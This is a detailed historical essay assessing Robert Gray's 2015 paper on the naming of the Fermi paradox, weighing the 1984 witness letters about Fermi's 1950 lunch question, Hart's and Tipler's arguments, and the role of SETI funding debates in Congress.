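# Robert Gray's "The Fermi Paradox Is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox"

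## What did Robert Gray argue, and why did the name matter to him?

The Galaxy is old and holds something like a hundred billion stars, so many scientists expect that other technological civilisations exist and that we should have noticed them by now. Nobody has found a sign of one. This conflict is usually called the "Fermi paradox", after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. In March 2015 the journal *Astrobiology* published Robert H. Gray's five-page paper *The Fermi Paradox Is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*. Gray, a data analyst in Chicago, thought both words in the name were wrong.

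The dispute is part of the history of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which mostly looks for radio or optical signals that nature would not produce. Stephen Garber, in a chapter of NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), dates the modern approach to 1959, when Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested that microwaves would be good for communicating between stars because they travel at the speed of light and cosmic dust does not absorb them. A year later, the astronomer Frank Drake listened to two nearby stars for two months from Green Bank, West Virginia. His one promising signal turned out to come from a secret military radar.

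In 1961 Drake wrote what became known as the Drake equation, $N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$, which estimates the number $N$ of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy. It multiplies together the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fractions on which life, then intelligence, then communicating technology arise, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Drake estimated $N$ at about 10,000, but critics later pointed out that scientists had hard data on only one of the factors.

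The Fermi paradox, in its usual form, assumes interstellar travel, which that formula does not require. Gray took as typical a 2002 version by Paul Horowitz, a Harvard researcher who has run SETI searches. Horowitz supposed that advanced civilisations have lived in the Galaxy for about a billion years, and that some of them have travelled between the stars and founded colonies. He then asked, "why have we not seen physical evidence of their visits?" That question leaves room for many answers. Gray's own summary of the paradox is stronger: if technological life existed anywhere else, we would see evidence of its visits; we do not, so either there is no such life or the lack of evidence needs some special explanation. Much of the later disagreement depends on which of these two versions a writer has in mind.

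### Gray's claims

Gray (1948–2021) had a master's degree in urban planning and policy analysis and ran his own data-analysis firm. Though not a professional astronomer, he was known for his search for the "Wow!" signal, a strong radio burst that Ohio State University's Big Ear telescope recorded on 15 August 1977. He looked for it for about fifteen years with a 12-foot dish in his backyard, and also used professional instruments, including the Very Large Array in New Mexico, but he never found it. He wanted searches for extraterrestrial intelligence to continue, which doesn't make him wrong about the Fermi paradox but does explain why a point of terminology bothered him so much.

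His paper contains at least five claims, and it helps to keep them apart:

1. Fermi did not doubt that intelligent life exists elsewhere.
2. Fermi did doubt that interstellar travel is feasible.
3. The astronomer Michael Hart was the first to publish the argument from absence, "they are not here; therefore they do not exist", in 1975. The physicist Frank Tipler extended it in 1980.
4. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, which is 27 years after the lunch and two years after Hart's paper.
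5. There is no paradox. Hart's argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that rejects an assumption because it leads to a false or absurd conclusion, and this one needs several premises that nobody knows to be true.

The two claims about Fermi's opinions rest on what three physicists remembered, in 1984, of a conversation in 1950. Anyone with a good library can check the claims about Hart's priority and the age of the label, because they concern publications. The claim that there is no paradox is a matter of logic and doesn't depend on what Fermi said, so one could accept Gray's history and reject his logic, or the reverse. To match the corrected history, Gray wanted to call the inference that aliens do not exist the "Hart-Tipler argument" and what Fermi asked "Fermi's question."

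*The Fermi Question* (2015), a post on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, summarised Gray's paper within days of its publication and drew 78 comments. Gray reached a much wider public in January 2016 with *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*, published on Scientific American's blog network. There he called the paradox "a myth" but the Drake equation "perfectly genuine", because Drake really did write it.

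### The money

Gray objected to the name partly because it deprives Hart and Tipler of credit, but he was more concerned about its effect on funding. Hart had concluded from his argument that a big search for radio messages was probably a waste of time and money. Gray believed that Fermi's name and the word "paradox" gave this advice more weight than it deserved, and that it might still be discouraging research. As evidence, he cited the US Congress's decisions to stop funding NASA's SETI programme in 1981 and again in 1993.

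The Senate's debate of 30 July 1981 is in the Congressional Record, and Cosmic Search's *Letters* (1982), the correspondence page of a SETI magazine, reprinted it. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin proposed an amendment barring NASA from spending anything on techniques for finding intelligent patterns in extraterrestrial radio signals. He first argued that a full programme would cost at least $50.9 million over ten years, while Congress was trying hard to cut spending. He then said there was "an excellent chance that extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist", citing an article by Tipler in the April 1981 issue of *Physics Today*. The argument was that beings able to communicate between the stars would have learned to travel between them, and would already be here. He added that a message might be more than a million years old and its senders extinct, and closed by saying that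 the programme would send taxpayers "exactly the wrong signal". Senators Garn and Huddleston, speaking for the two sides of the chamber, accepted the amendment without argument.

Fermi's name does not occur anywhere in the exchange, and the body of Gray's paper correctly reports that Proxmire cited Tipler. But in the abstract Gray writes that the *Fermi paradox* was "cited in the U. S. Congress as a reason for killing NASA's SETI program", and in the Scientific American version he likewise has Proxmire citing the mistaken paradox. This is the same conflation that Gray objected to in other people. If anything, the episode counts against his worry about Fermi's name, because the argument did harm with only the authority of Tipler, a professor of mathematical physics at Tulane University, behind it.

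It is uncertain how much harm even Tipler did. Proxmire had given the SETI programme one of his "Golden Fleece" awards for wasteful spending in 1978, two years before Tipler's first paper on the subject, and Congress had cut the $2 million that NASA wanted. In 1981 Proxmire told the Senate that the 1978 rationale still applied. That November he sent the speech to Barry Perlman, a SETI supporter in Florida, but in the accompanying letter he focused on usefulness, writing that a signal was unlikely to arrive and even less likely to contain valuable technology.

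However, the way the ban ended suggests that the scientific objection probably did matter to Proxmire. The astronomer Carl Sagan persuaded him that the programme had scientific merit, and according to NASA's volume, Proxmire then agreed not to oppose it and Congress restored the funding for fiscal year 1983. A senator who cared only about the $50.9 million would presumably have been harder to persuade. Supporters of SETI at the time certainly thought the scientific objection mattered to him, and they blamed Tipler. Perlman complained that Proxmire had "cited heavily" from Tipler. The editors of Cosmic Search joked in reply to Tipler that any civilisation with its own Proxmire would never have launched the self-replicating probes on which Tipler's reasoning depends. Neither Perlman nor the editors mentioned Fermi.

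The 1993 decision gives Gray's argument less support. NASA had begun observing on 12 October 1992 under the name High-Resolution Microwave Survey, and planned to spend $100 million over ten years. In September 1993, Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada offered a last-minute amendment to end the survey. *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reports that senators voted 77 to 23 to end it, despite "rather impassioned speeches" by three senators. The survey accounted for $12.3 million of an $87 billion bill. AIP reported that the final version of the bill left $1 million, to be used only for closing the survey down.

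Bryan cited the deficit and what he saw as the absurdity of the whole enterprise. He calculated that the same money would build 150 houses in Nevada, and The Independent quoted him on a "great Martian chase". Ridicule had been a problem for years. Veggeberg's *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* reports that when the House voted to strip the programme of its fiscal 1993 funding, congressional staff said the trouble was the "giggle factor", or how easily a member could get into print by joking about little green men.

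Garber's explanation, in NASA's volume, is almost wholly political. The programme took less than a tenth of one percent of NASA's budget, so it had no large contractors to lobby for it and provided few jobs in anyone's district. NASA had just fought for the space station and a new rocket motor and had little influence left. Neither biologists nor astronomers regarded SETI as quite theirs. Bryan also refused to meet the scientists, so nobody could persuade him as Sagan had persuaded Proxmire. Garber discusses the Fermi paradox among the scientific arguments about SETI, but doesn't give it as a reason for the cancellation.

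Something resembling an argument from absence did come up in 1993. Bryan pointed out that NASA had found nothing after almost a year of observing, and a few months later President Clinton's science adviser, John Gibbons, said that if anything were obviously out there "we would have gotten some signal" by then. Gray attacks this inference too, but it starts from the lack of signals rather than the lack of visitors, which was Hart's starting point. An unsuccessful search can discourage people even if they don't rely on Hart, Tipler or Fermi.

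### American funding since 1993

Gray wrote that since Bryan's amendment "no U. S. government funds have been appropriated for searches". In Scientific American this became the broader claim that no searches in the United States had received government funds. The narrower wording is safer. Garber, whose chapter Gray cites for the cancellation, found no significant effort after 1993 to revive a dedicated NASA project, but he also reports in the same NASA volume that the government had awarded grants to individual SETI investigators. One grant, awarded through NASA's ordinary peer review, went to the astronomer Jill Tarter for developing SETI technology, and there may have been a couple of others like it.

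The federal government also helped in other ways. When the private SETI Institute took over half of the cancelled survey and ran it until 2004 as Project Phoenix, wealthy donors from the computer industry paid for it and NASA lent equipment. The institute's next instrument, the Allen Telescope Array, cost $50 million in private money to build, but its operation relied partly on the federal National Science Foundation. In 2011 the foundation cut its support by 90 percent, California cut its contribution, and the dishes stood idle until December, when donations from the public and an arrangement with the Air Force brought them back into use.

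All of this is small compared with what Congress cancelled. *Scientific American's NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*, a later opinion piece, complained that NASA had no SETI programmes and did not ask astronomers to propose any. NASA now describes itself as "still very much interested in astrobiology and technosignatures", where technosignatures are signs of any kind of technology. The largest sum that Gray could point to in 2016 was private money from the investor Yuri Milner, who had promised $100 million over ten years to the Breakthrough Listen project, the same amount NASA had meant to spend on its survey. So Gray was right that the government had stopped funding a search programme of its own, but wrong if he meant that no federal money had reached SETI.

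### Whether any of this bears on the problem

In *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that the funding story was beside the point, because a possible influence on lawmakers "in a single country" cannot affect the value of research on the paradox. He considered names a matter for the history and administration of science. Planetary nebulae have nothing to do with planets, but astronomers still study them under that name.

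This seems plainly correct as a point about whether the problem is real, since a senator's misuse of a puzzle does not make it go away. But it does not quite answer Gray's complaint that the name gives a weak argument unearned authority. The term "planetary nebula" misleads beginners, but no one has used it to argue for closing an observatory. Gray and Ćirković were closer on policy than the tone of the reply suggests. Ćirković agreed that nobody should treat the paradox as an objection to SETI, and he held that it stimulates work in the field. Gray's complaint still lacks an example of a search that lost its funding because of Fermi's name rather than Tipler's reasoning, and the votes of 1981 and 1993 do not provide one.

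## What did Fermi ask at lunch in 1950?

Fermi died in 1954 without publishing anything about extraterrestrial life, so anyone who wants to know what he meant by his question has to rely on the people who heard it. Three of them were still alive in 1984: Emil Konopinski, a nuclear physicist at Indiana University; Edward Teller, who had been central to developing the hydrogen bomb; and Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Eric Jones, a scientist at Los Alamos, wrote to each of them that year. He was editing a volume of conference papers on interstellar migration and wanted an accurate account for it because, he told Teller, the story was "slipping too rapidly into legend". Carl Sagan had helped spread the story but could not remember where he had heard it, while the physicist Hans Mark remembered hearing it retold at Los Alamos in the early 1950s. Jones printed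 the three men's replies and his own letters to them in Los Alamos report LA-10311-MS, *Where Is Everybody?* (1985).

Teller answered first, on 13 August 1984, with only Jones's letter to go on. Jones enclosed Teller's answer when he wrote to York, and Teller's and York's answers when he wrote to Konopinski. Where York or Konopinski agrees with Teller, the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent account would be, because he may be partly repeating what he had just read.

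Jones had also told each man the story as he knew it. In the version he sent to Teller, the conversation turned to interstellar travel or signalling, Fermi became absorbed in a quick calculation, and then announced, "If you are right, then where is ..." Jones explained the implication that if interstellar travel is feasible, beings from elsewhere would have filled the Galaxy long ago. He therefore gave the witnesses something close to Hart's argument before asking what they remembered.

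Jones's version also changed as he exchanged letters. Teller's reply mentioned flying saucers and faster-than-light travel, which Jones had not mentioned to him. Three weeks later Jones told York that, as people told the story, the conversation had been about "particularly faster-than-light travel", and he told Konopinski that it had included "flying saucers and the like". Jones may have got these details from Mark or someone else, but Teller's letter seems the more likely source.

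### The date

Teller thought the lunch took place "probably before 1950". York thought it was in the summer of 1950, 1951 or 1952, "very probably 1951". Jones had good reasons for settling on the summer of 1950, though neither man had picked it as the most likely date.

Konopinski remembered that the talk of saucers had reminded him of a recent *New Yorker* cartoon, which blamed the disappearance of New York's rubbish bins on little green men carrying them off to a flying saucer. Jones traced the cartoon, published on 20 May 1950, to Alan Dunn. York remembered that he was visiting Los Alamos to prepare for the Greenhouse nuclear test named George, which took place on 8 May 1951. If both men were right, the lunch took place between those dates. Fermi visited the laboratory every summer in those years, and the only summer in that period was 1950. When Jones sent Konopinski the cartoon, Konopinski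 replied that he was "now certain" of the summer of 1950, because the drawing had been fresh in his mind at the time.

The laboratory's attendance and travel records might have confirmed this, but they no longer exist. Teller's earlier date is barely possible. According to Dyson's biographical memoir *Edward Teller* (2007), Teller left Los Alamos in 1946 for the University of Chicago, where Fermi was a colleague and close friend, and came back in June 1949. A lunch in the summer of 1949 would fit his movements, but Konopinski would have to be wrong about the cartoon and York about the test. Jones called the 1950 date "quite probable" in his report, but gave the year without qualification in *Where is everybody?*, the shorter version he published in *Physics Today* that August.

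### Three accounts of the conversation

The men walked to Fuller Lodge, where they ate, and Fermi asked his question at the table. Their accounts compare as follows.

| | Konopinski | Teller | York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi's words | "But where is everybody?" | "Where is everybody?" | "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?" |
| People at the table | Four, he thought | "Maybe approximately eight" | Four |
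| Talk on the walk | Flying saucers, the cartoon, whether saucers could exceed the speed of light | Flying saucers (a vague memory), the odds of faster-than-light motion | No memory of it |
| How the question arose | It "surprised us" | "From the clear blue", during talk of something else | "Virtually apropos of nothing" |
| What followed | Laughter | Laughter, and perhaps a remark about distances | Calculations by Fermi, then reasons why nobody had visited |

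The wording is the least troublesome point, although Gray sensibly allowed that the witnesses may have picked up the phrase from Jones. Teller did not simply accept what Jones offered him, and wrote that he was sure only that the quotation beginning "If you are right" was wrong, because Fermi "did not tie his question to any conversation" then going on. With those four words, Fermi would have been rebutting someone who had just argued for aliens or star travel, rather than changing the subject.

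York and Konopinski also remembered being surprised, which supports Teller. But York added in brackets that the question was perhaps connected to the earlier talk "in the way you describe", though he did not remember that himself. Konopinski's "But" could also reflect such a connection. Jones left both York's concession and Teller's flat rejection of the quotation out of the narrative part of his report, so they appear only in the letters.

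Jones also overstated how certain the headcount was. He wrote that Konopinski and York were "quite certain" there were only four at lunch, but Konopinski wrote that he thought there were four, "just as Herb York remembers it", so this is largely York's count. If Teller's count of eight is closer, there were other witnesses whom Jones never identified.

In his letter, Teller recalled Fermi asking him how likely it was that clear evidence of a material object moving faster than light would appear within ten years. Teller said one in a million. Fermi replied that this was much too low and that the probability was more like ten percent, which Teller called "the well known figure for a Fermi miracle". (Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Enrico Fermi* attributes to him a definition of a miracle as anything with a probability below 20 percent.) Konopinski did not remember the figures,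 except that they "changed rapidly as Edward and Fermi bounced arguments off each other".

This is the only estimate bearing on travel that anyone remembered Fermi making, and it was a hundred thousand times higher than Teller's. Gray's paper leaves it out. The estimate is limited evidence, since Fermi called what he was estimating a miracle and so did not expect it, and slower ships could cross between stars if their crews or machines had enough time. Teller was also "not certain" that the exchange took place on the same day as the question. Still, the estimate does not fit well with the picture of Fermi as a sceptic about star travel whose companions all understood him that way.

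The witnesses' accounts of what happened after the question hardly overlap. Konopinski reported only laughter. Teller did not believe that much came of the question, "except perhaps a statement" that the nearest living beings might be very far away and that we live "somewhere in the sticks", a long way from the crowded centre of the Galaxy. He did not say who made the statement. Only York remembered Fermi going on to develop an argument.

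### What Gray took from York

Gray quoted a passage from each letter and concluded that the accounts "make it clear" that Fermi was questioning interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. In his abstract, he wrote more cautiously that Fermi was "apparently suggesting" that travel "may not be feasible". He conceded that Konopinski did not address the matter, and he took Teller's remark about distances to imply that travel is difficult. By Gray's account, only York "clearly recalled" Fermi questioning the feasibility of travel. Centauri Dreams attributed Gray's reading to all three men, despite his concession about Konopinski.

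According to York's letter, Fermi followed his question by estimating the probability of Earth-like planets, of life given such a planet, of humans given life, and the likely rise and duration of high technology. He concluded that "we ought to have been visited long ago and many times over". York recalled that Fermi then suggested why nobody had come. Interstellar flight might be impossible, it might never be worth the effort, or technological civilisation might not last long enough.

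Gray's excerpt from York's letter begins at "he went on to conclude", leaving out the calculations and the sentence about visits that come before it. Someone who knows the letter only from Gray therefore sees Fermi listing obstacles, but does not learn that, by York's account, he had just calculated that visitors should have arrived. This omission is serious because the absence of aliens from Earth is remarkable only if there was some reason to expect them, and the calculation gave one. Gray wrote that none of the witnesses reported Fermi suggesting that the absence was a paradox. None of them used the word, but York did describe a failed expectation, which may or may not count as a paradox depending on the definition.

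Gray quoted the part of York's account that York trusted least. Immediately after it York wrote, "I am much hazier about these last remarks", and told Jones that he should "probably discount them". Gray mentions neither statement. He could hardly have missed them, since his bibliography lists the full report and notes that the *Physics Today* version lacks the full correspondence. Even the shorter version, which drops the advice to discount the remarks, tells readers that York "confessed to being hazy" about them. Gray's excerpt also omits the words "As I recall", which began York's sentence. It is hard to say that York recalled the remarks clearly when he told Jones to discount them.

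Even if York was right about the reasons, only the first is that interstellar travel is infeasible. The second explicitly allows that it may be possible and concerns whether anyone would bother. The third concerns how long civilisations survive, which would also limit how many there were to find by radio at any one time. York joined the three with "or" and did not say which Fermi preferred. Gray suggested renaming the paradox "Fermi's question about the feasibility of interstellar travel", which treats one of the three reasons as the meaning of the question.

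Gray's popular account in Scientific American makes his case look stronger by changing the order of events. There, the men are chatting about the cartoon, Fermi asks "Where is everybody?", and then "the conversation turned to the feasibility of interstellar travel". In the letters, the discussion of faster-than-light travel comes before the question. Konopinski placed it before they reached the table, and Teller put other, more "down-to-earth" talk in between. The only later remarks about travel are the ones York asked Jones to discount, unless one counts Teller's comment about distance. The order matters because discussion that follows a question is much better evidence of how people understood it than talk that ended before they sat down.

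According to the same article, York seemed to have "the clearest memory" of the three. Jones wrote that York was clearest on one thing, the date, but York preferred 1951, which Jones had to reject. York also remembered nothing of the walk.

A reader can restore the missing sentence and still accept Gray's conclusion. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" I* quotes York on the calculations and on the many visits we ought to have had, yet follows Gray in holding that Fermi did not regard the absence of aliens as paradoxical. It treats the reasons as Fermi's considered answer and also leaves out York's warning about them. One can interpret York's letter to mean that Fermi, having several explanations, was not deeply puzzled, but Gray's readers needed the missing sentence to judge that interpretation.

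There are also reasons to be cautious about the sentence itself. No other witness mentioned calculations after the question, and Teller's impression that little came of the conversation counts somewhat against them. Jones's letter of inquiry had already told York that Fermi became engrossed in a calculation. The steps York listed resemble the Drake equation, as Jones pointed out, and by 1984 that formula had been familiar for two decades, so York may have used it to fill in a dim memory of Fermi calculating. But York placed the calculations after the question, while Jones's version had one before it, which suggests that York was not just repeating what Jones had told him. York's warning also probably applies only to the reasons, since he described the calculations without hedging. The expectation of visits is therefore better attested than the doubts about travel, though both come from York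 alone.

### Ćirković's reading

In a footnote to his 2016 reply, Ćirković disputed Gray's use of the letters. He argued that the passages from Teller and York "actually refer to low spatiotemporal density of extraterrestrials", meaning that few of them live within reach of us at any given time. On this view, Teller was describing how thinly inhabited our part of the Galaxy is. York raised the short lifetimes of civilisations, which Ćirković took as the "main reason" they do not travel between the stars. Travel would make sense if they lasted longer, so the passages do not imply that it is infeasible.

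This works fairly well for Teller. Someone who lives in the sticks is far from the neighbours because there are few houses nearby, and Teller mentioned distance without calling it impassable. Gray's reading is also reasonable, though, since great distances would explain a lack of visitors only if they were hard to cross. On York, Ćirković overreaches in the opposite direction from Gray. York listed short lifetimes last and did not present them as the main reason. His first item, that interstellar flight might be impossible, is a doubt about feasibility.

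Ćirković discussed the quotations as Gray had given them and did not mention the sentence about visits, which would have helped his case far more than the point about density. He may not have thought it worth the trouble. He called the historical record "ambiguous" on whether Fermi doubted only travel, found it implausible that Fermi had thought of just one answer, and considered the matter irrelevant to the problem as scientists now discuss it.

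### What Fermi doubted

The letters support Gray's claim that Fermi did not doubt the existence of aliens, but only in the sense that none of the three witnesses reported him expressing such a doubt. All the reasons that York remembered assume that civilisations arise somewhere and then fail to reach us. If Fermi calculated that we should have had many visits, he must have started from generous estimates of how often life and technology appear. The letters therefore give no support for citing him as having concluded that we are alone. They also don't show that he was confident that aliens exist, because Jones did not ask the witnesses about that and Fermi could have run through the calculation without believing its inputs.

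The claim that Fermi meant interstellar travel is infeasible is much weaker. It depends on one of three alternatives in a sentence that York disowned, and on a remark about distance that Teller introduced with "perhaps" and did not attribute to Fermi. Fermi may well have raised the possibility, but the letters don't justify calling it his opinion, let alone the point of his question.

All the testimony, on both sides, dates from 34 years after the lunch. In the introduction to his memoirs, which Dyson quotes, Teller warned that memories "delete some events and magnify others" and that recalling the past alters the recollection. Reviewers did find mistakes in the memoirs' stories. *The Origin of the "Fermi Paradox"* (Martin, 2018) describes the history of Fermi's question as "now (relatively) straightforward". That is fair if it means we know that Fermi asked it and roughly when, but there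 is no comparable agreement about what he meant.

No older document settles the matter either. Prantzos, in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013), knew of no written record of the question from the first ten years after the lunch. Jones thanked Mark for his memory of the early retelling but did not print what Mark told him. Mark's account might have shown how people at Los Alamos understood Fermi before anyone had heard of Hart.

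## How did Fermi's name become attached to Hart's argument?

Gray wanted people to stop using Fermi's name for an argument that Hart published in June 1975 in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*. *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) does not mention Fermi or use the word "paradox". Hart's reasoning does not depend on the lunch story, though he may have known it, because he cites *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, in which Carl Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky put Fermi's question at the head of a chapter.

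### What Hart and Tipler argued

Hart began with what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He allowed that some might have visited, provided that none had settled. He reasoned that any intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised it, so since they are not here, they do not exist. Gray quotes this short form as Hart's claim, but Hart called it "rather loose" and "clearly incomplete", because Fact A might have some other explanation. He spent most of his paper trying to rule out other explanations, which he sorted into four kinds.

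According to physical explanations, travel between the stars is too hard. At a tenth of the speed of light, a one-way trip to Sirius, one of the nearest stars, takes 88 years. Hart suggested that travellers might sleep through it in suspended animation, or that aliens might live for thousands of years, but he thought the least demanding solution was a ship on which several generations could live and die. He also calculated how much fuel the trip would need. A ship of mass $M$ at that speed has a kinetic energy of about $0.005Mc^2$, and fusing a mass $F$ of hydrogen into helium releases about $0.007Fc^2$. If a third of the released energy goes into moving the ship, then $0.005M = 0.007F/3$, so $F = 2.14M$, and the ship and its fuel together weigh $3.14M$. The ship also has to slow down at the other end, so Hart multiplied by 3.14 again and got a starting weight of nearly ten times $M$. He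 considered about nine tons of hydrogen for each ton of ship "a rather modest requirement".

Most of the explanations for Fact A that Hart knew of were sociological. Aliens might prefer spiritual contemplation to exploring, destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or keep the Earth as a kind of wildlife reserve. Hart replied that any such explanation must hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history after it learns to travel in space. Even one that worked 90 percent of the time would not be enough. A taste for contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of a planet of Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants were still at home a thousand years later, or why nobody came from Altair. Hart also objected that nobody had suggested a scientific way to test any of these ideas.

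Hart tested the temporal explanations, in which the others have not had time to arrive, by estimating how long it would take us to reach them. In his scenario, we send expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light years, and the colonies there later send out their own. If nobody pauses between trips, the frontier moves outwards at a tenth of the speed of light and crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each pause lasts about as long as a voyage, the time roughly doubles. Hart therefore reckoned that anyone who began exploring more than 2 million years ago could have been here by now. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, five thousand times as long. Lack of time could explain Fact A only if the first starfaring species appeared very late in that history, less than 2 million years before ours. Hart thought this possible but "highly unlikely".

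In the remaining explanations, aliens did come but are not here now. If they first came within the last 5,000 years, either something kept every civilisation away until then, or they happened to arrive very close to the start of our own space age. If they came 50 million years ago, one has to explain why nobody has come since and stayed. Hart did not discuss his reasons for rejecting UFOs, since very few astronomers believed in them.

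Hart concluded that we are very likely the only intelligent beings in the Galaxy, and that our descendants will probably occupy most of its habitable planets. But he allowed that they might meet a few civilisations that had never taken up star travel, though the number "should be small, and could well be zero". Gray's abstract therefore overstates Hart's certainty when it describes him as taking the absence of aliens here "as proof" that they exist nowhere.

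Tipler was that certain, and titled his 1980 paper *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*. It replaces Hart's colonists with machines that can build copies of themselves. Gray quotes Tipler's estimate that such a machine, with roughly human intelligence and present-day rockets, could explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. This is hundreds of times slower than Hart's frontier, but still only 3 percent of the Galaxy's age, and nobody has to spend generations on a ship. Hart had mentioned robots in a single sentence, as a possible crew for ships carrying frozen embryos, and had listed the idea among "highly speculative" ones. In 1981 Tipler extended his conclusion from the Galaxy to the whole Universe. Gray, writing for Scientific American, called this "an awfully long leap" from the absence of aliens on one planet.

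### Fermi's question in print

Fermi's question appeared in print in 1963, twelve years before Hart's paper, in a footnote to Sagan's *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Flight*. Sagan argued that starships travelling close to the speed of light were feasible. He supposed that the Galaxy had a million technical civilisations, each launching one ship a year. If the ships chose their targets at random, he estimated, every star would be visited about once every 100,000 years. A planet with intelligent but pre-technical inhabitants would attract more interest, perhaps a visit every few thousand years, so aliens might have come to Earth within historical times. Sagan wrote in the footnote that others had "seriously raised" this possibility before, including Fermi, who had introduced the problem at Los Alamos with the words "Where are they?" Sagan dated the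 conversation to the Second World War, several years too early.

Gray took Sagan to mean that Fermi thought recent visitors would have left evidence, and therefore that none had come. This is hard to reconcile with the footnote, which belongs to a sentence about contact being possible and names Fermi as someone who had raised that possibility. Sagan's paper, the first publication to use Fermi's question, treats star travel as feasible and past visits as worth looking for. It discusses how one might recognise a visit in old legends. Sagan gave the example of the Tlingit people of the north-west coast of America, whose oral account of French ships that arrived in 1786 was still accurate enough a century later for the event to be recognisable. He also thought that a Babylonian story about the origin of Sumerian civilisation deserved serious study.

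NASA's *Project Cyclops* report of 1971, a design study for a system to detect extraterrestrial life, instead used the question to cast doubt on the idea that interstellar travel is easy, much as Gray thought Fermi had meant it. In a passage that Gray quotes from the report, Bernard Oliver and John Billingham considered whether humanity should keep radio silence for safety. They wrote that if interstellar travel were much easier than they predicted, silence would give no real protection, but then one would have to answer Fermi's "Where are they?"

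The puzzle also circulated without Fermi's name. At a 1965 symposium, the RAND scientist Stephen Dole asked where everybody was if there were so many advanced forms of life around, and he did not attribute the question to anyone.

### The label

Gray found no use of the phrase "Fermi paradox" before March 1977, when the physicist David Stephenson wrote of "Fermi's paradox", in quotation marks, in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. Stephenson mentioned Hart in the same sentence. Because the phrase appeared so soon after Hart's paper and so long after the lunch, Gray inferred that it had more to do with Hart's argument than with Fermi.

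However, a 1975 paper in the same journal by the English engineer David Viewing had already connected Fermi with a paradox. Webb (2015) quotes it in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens . . . WHERE IS EVERYBODY?* "This, then, is the paradox", Viewing wrote: our logic assures us that "they must be there. And yet we do not see them." According to Webb, Viewing acknowledged that Fermi was the first to ask the question and that it leads to a paradox. Webb therefore considers this the first paper to refer directly to the Fermi paradox, though the quotation does not contain that phrase. Gray cites Viewing's paper as a "somewhat similar argument" to Hart's but does not mention that it credits Fermi or uses the word "paradox".

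Hart and Viewing both published in 1975, and Viewing could have taken the idea from Hart if Hart's paper came out first. The page numbers suggest that it did, although some accounts put Viewing's first. Hart's article begins on page 128 of his journal's volume for that year and Viewing's on page 735 of his, so Viewing's very probably came out some months after June. He may have read Hart in the meantime, although Webb lists him among four people who discovered the puzzle independently. Either way, he did not adopt Hart's conclusion that we are alone. By Gray's own account, Viewing thought that aliens might exist and that we should look for their probes as well as their signals, so he was using Fermi's name and the word "paradox" for an open problem.

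Stephenson also kept the problem and Hart's solution apart. In the sentence Gray quotes, he calls Hart's view "the first and simplest answer to 'Fermi's paradox'", which implies that there are others. Gray wrote in Scientific American that the confusion "evidently started" with Stephenson, because he had cited Hart's idea as one possible answer to Fermi's question. But citing it that way is not a confusion, since Gray's own paper describes Hart's argument as the simplest answer to that question, if one assumes interstellar travel and colonisation.

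In 2014 Stephenson told Gray how he had come to use the phrase. He recalled that in the 1970s people used the word "paradox" in conversation for the problems facing SETI researchers, and often mentioned Sagan's story about Fermi. He added the quotation marks as "an apology" for putting a short label on "a large and indistinct field of conjecture". He was remembering events from 37 years earlier, so his account calls for the same caution as the letters of 1984, but a detail in Gray's paper supports it. The organisers of a conference session on the Fermi paradox in April 1977 are unlikely to have got the name from an article published only the month before, so the phrase was probably already in use among the people who went to such meetings.

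An early popular account also linked the label to the anecdote. Heppenheimer (1979), in *Toward Distant Suns*, opens a chapter called "The Fermi Paradox" with Fermi startling a dinner party in 1943 by asking where the extraterrestrials were. According to Heppenheimer, Fermi meant that advanced civilisations should be easy to detect and might occasionally visit, so it is surprising that we see neither them nor their visits. Most of this is unrelated to Hart's argument, which concerned only extraterrestrials on Earth.

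Gray's dates are still relevant, because the puzzle had attracted little attention before 1975. Even Webb, who keeps Fermi's name for it, believes that Hart's paper did more than any other to create widespread interest in it. People probably needed a name for the problem by 1977 because of Hart, and they probably chose Fermi's because of Sagan's story. This origin is more complicated than the one Gray gave. Martin likewise describes the history of the "Paradox" as less straightforward than that of the question.

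### Forerunners and rival names

Gray's claim that Hart was the first to publish the argument from absence also needs some qualification. In Bernard de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* (1686), a speaker makes the same inference about the Moon, objecting that if it had inhabitants, they would already have come to us.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, came closer to the modern version in 1933. According to Webb, he noted that people denied the existence of other civilisations because such beings would have visited the Earth, and because they would have given us some sign of themselves. Tsiolkovsky was replying to this argument, so he presumably did not think he had invented it. He believed that life must exist around many other stars, that advanced beings considered humanity not yet ready for a visit, and that our instruments were too weak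 to pick up their signs. Few people knew of these writings before the end of the Soviet era, and there is no reason to think they influenced Hart. Unlike Hart, neither Tsiolkovsky nor Fontenelle estimated how long colonisation would take or worked through the alternatives. Gray would have been safer calling Hart the first to develop the argument in detail.

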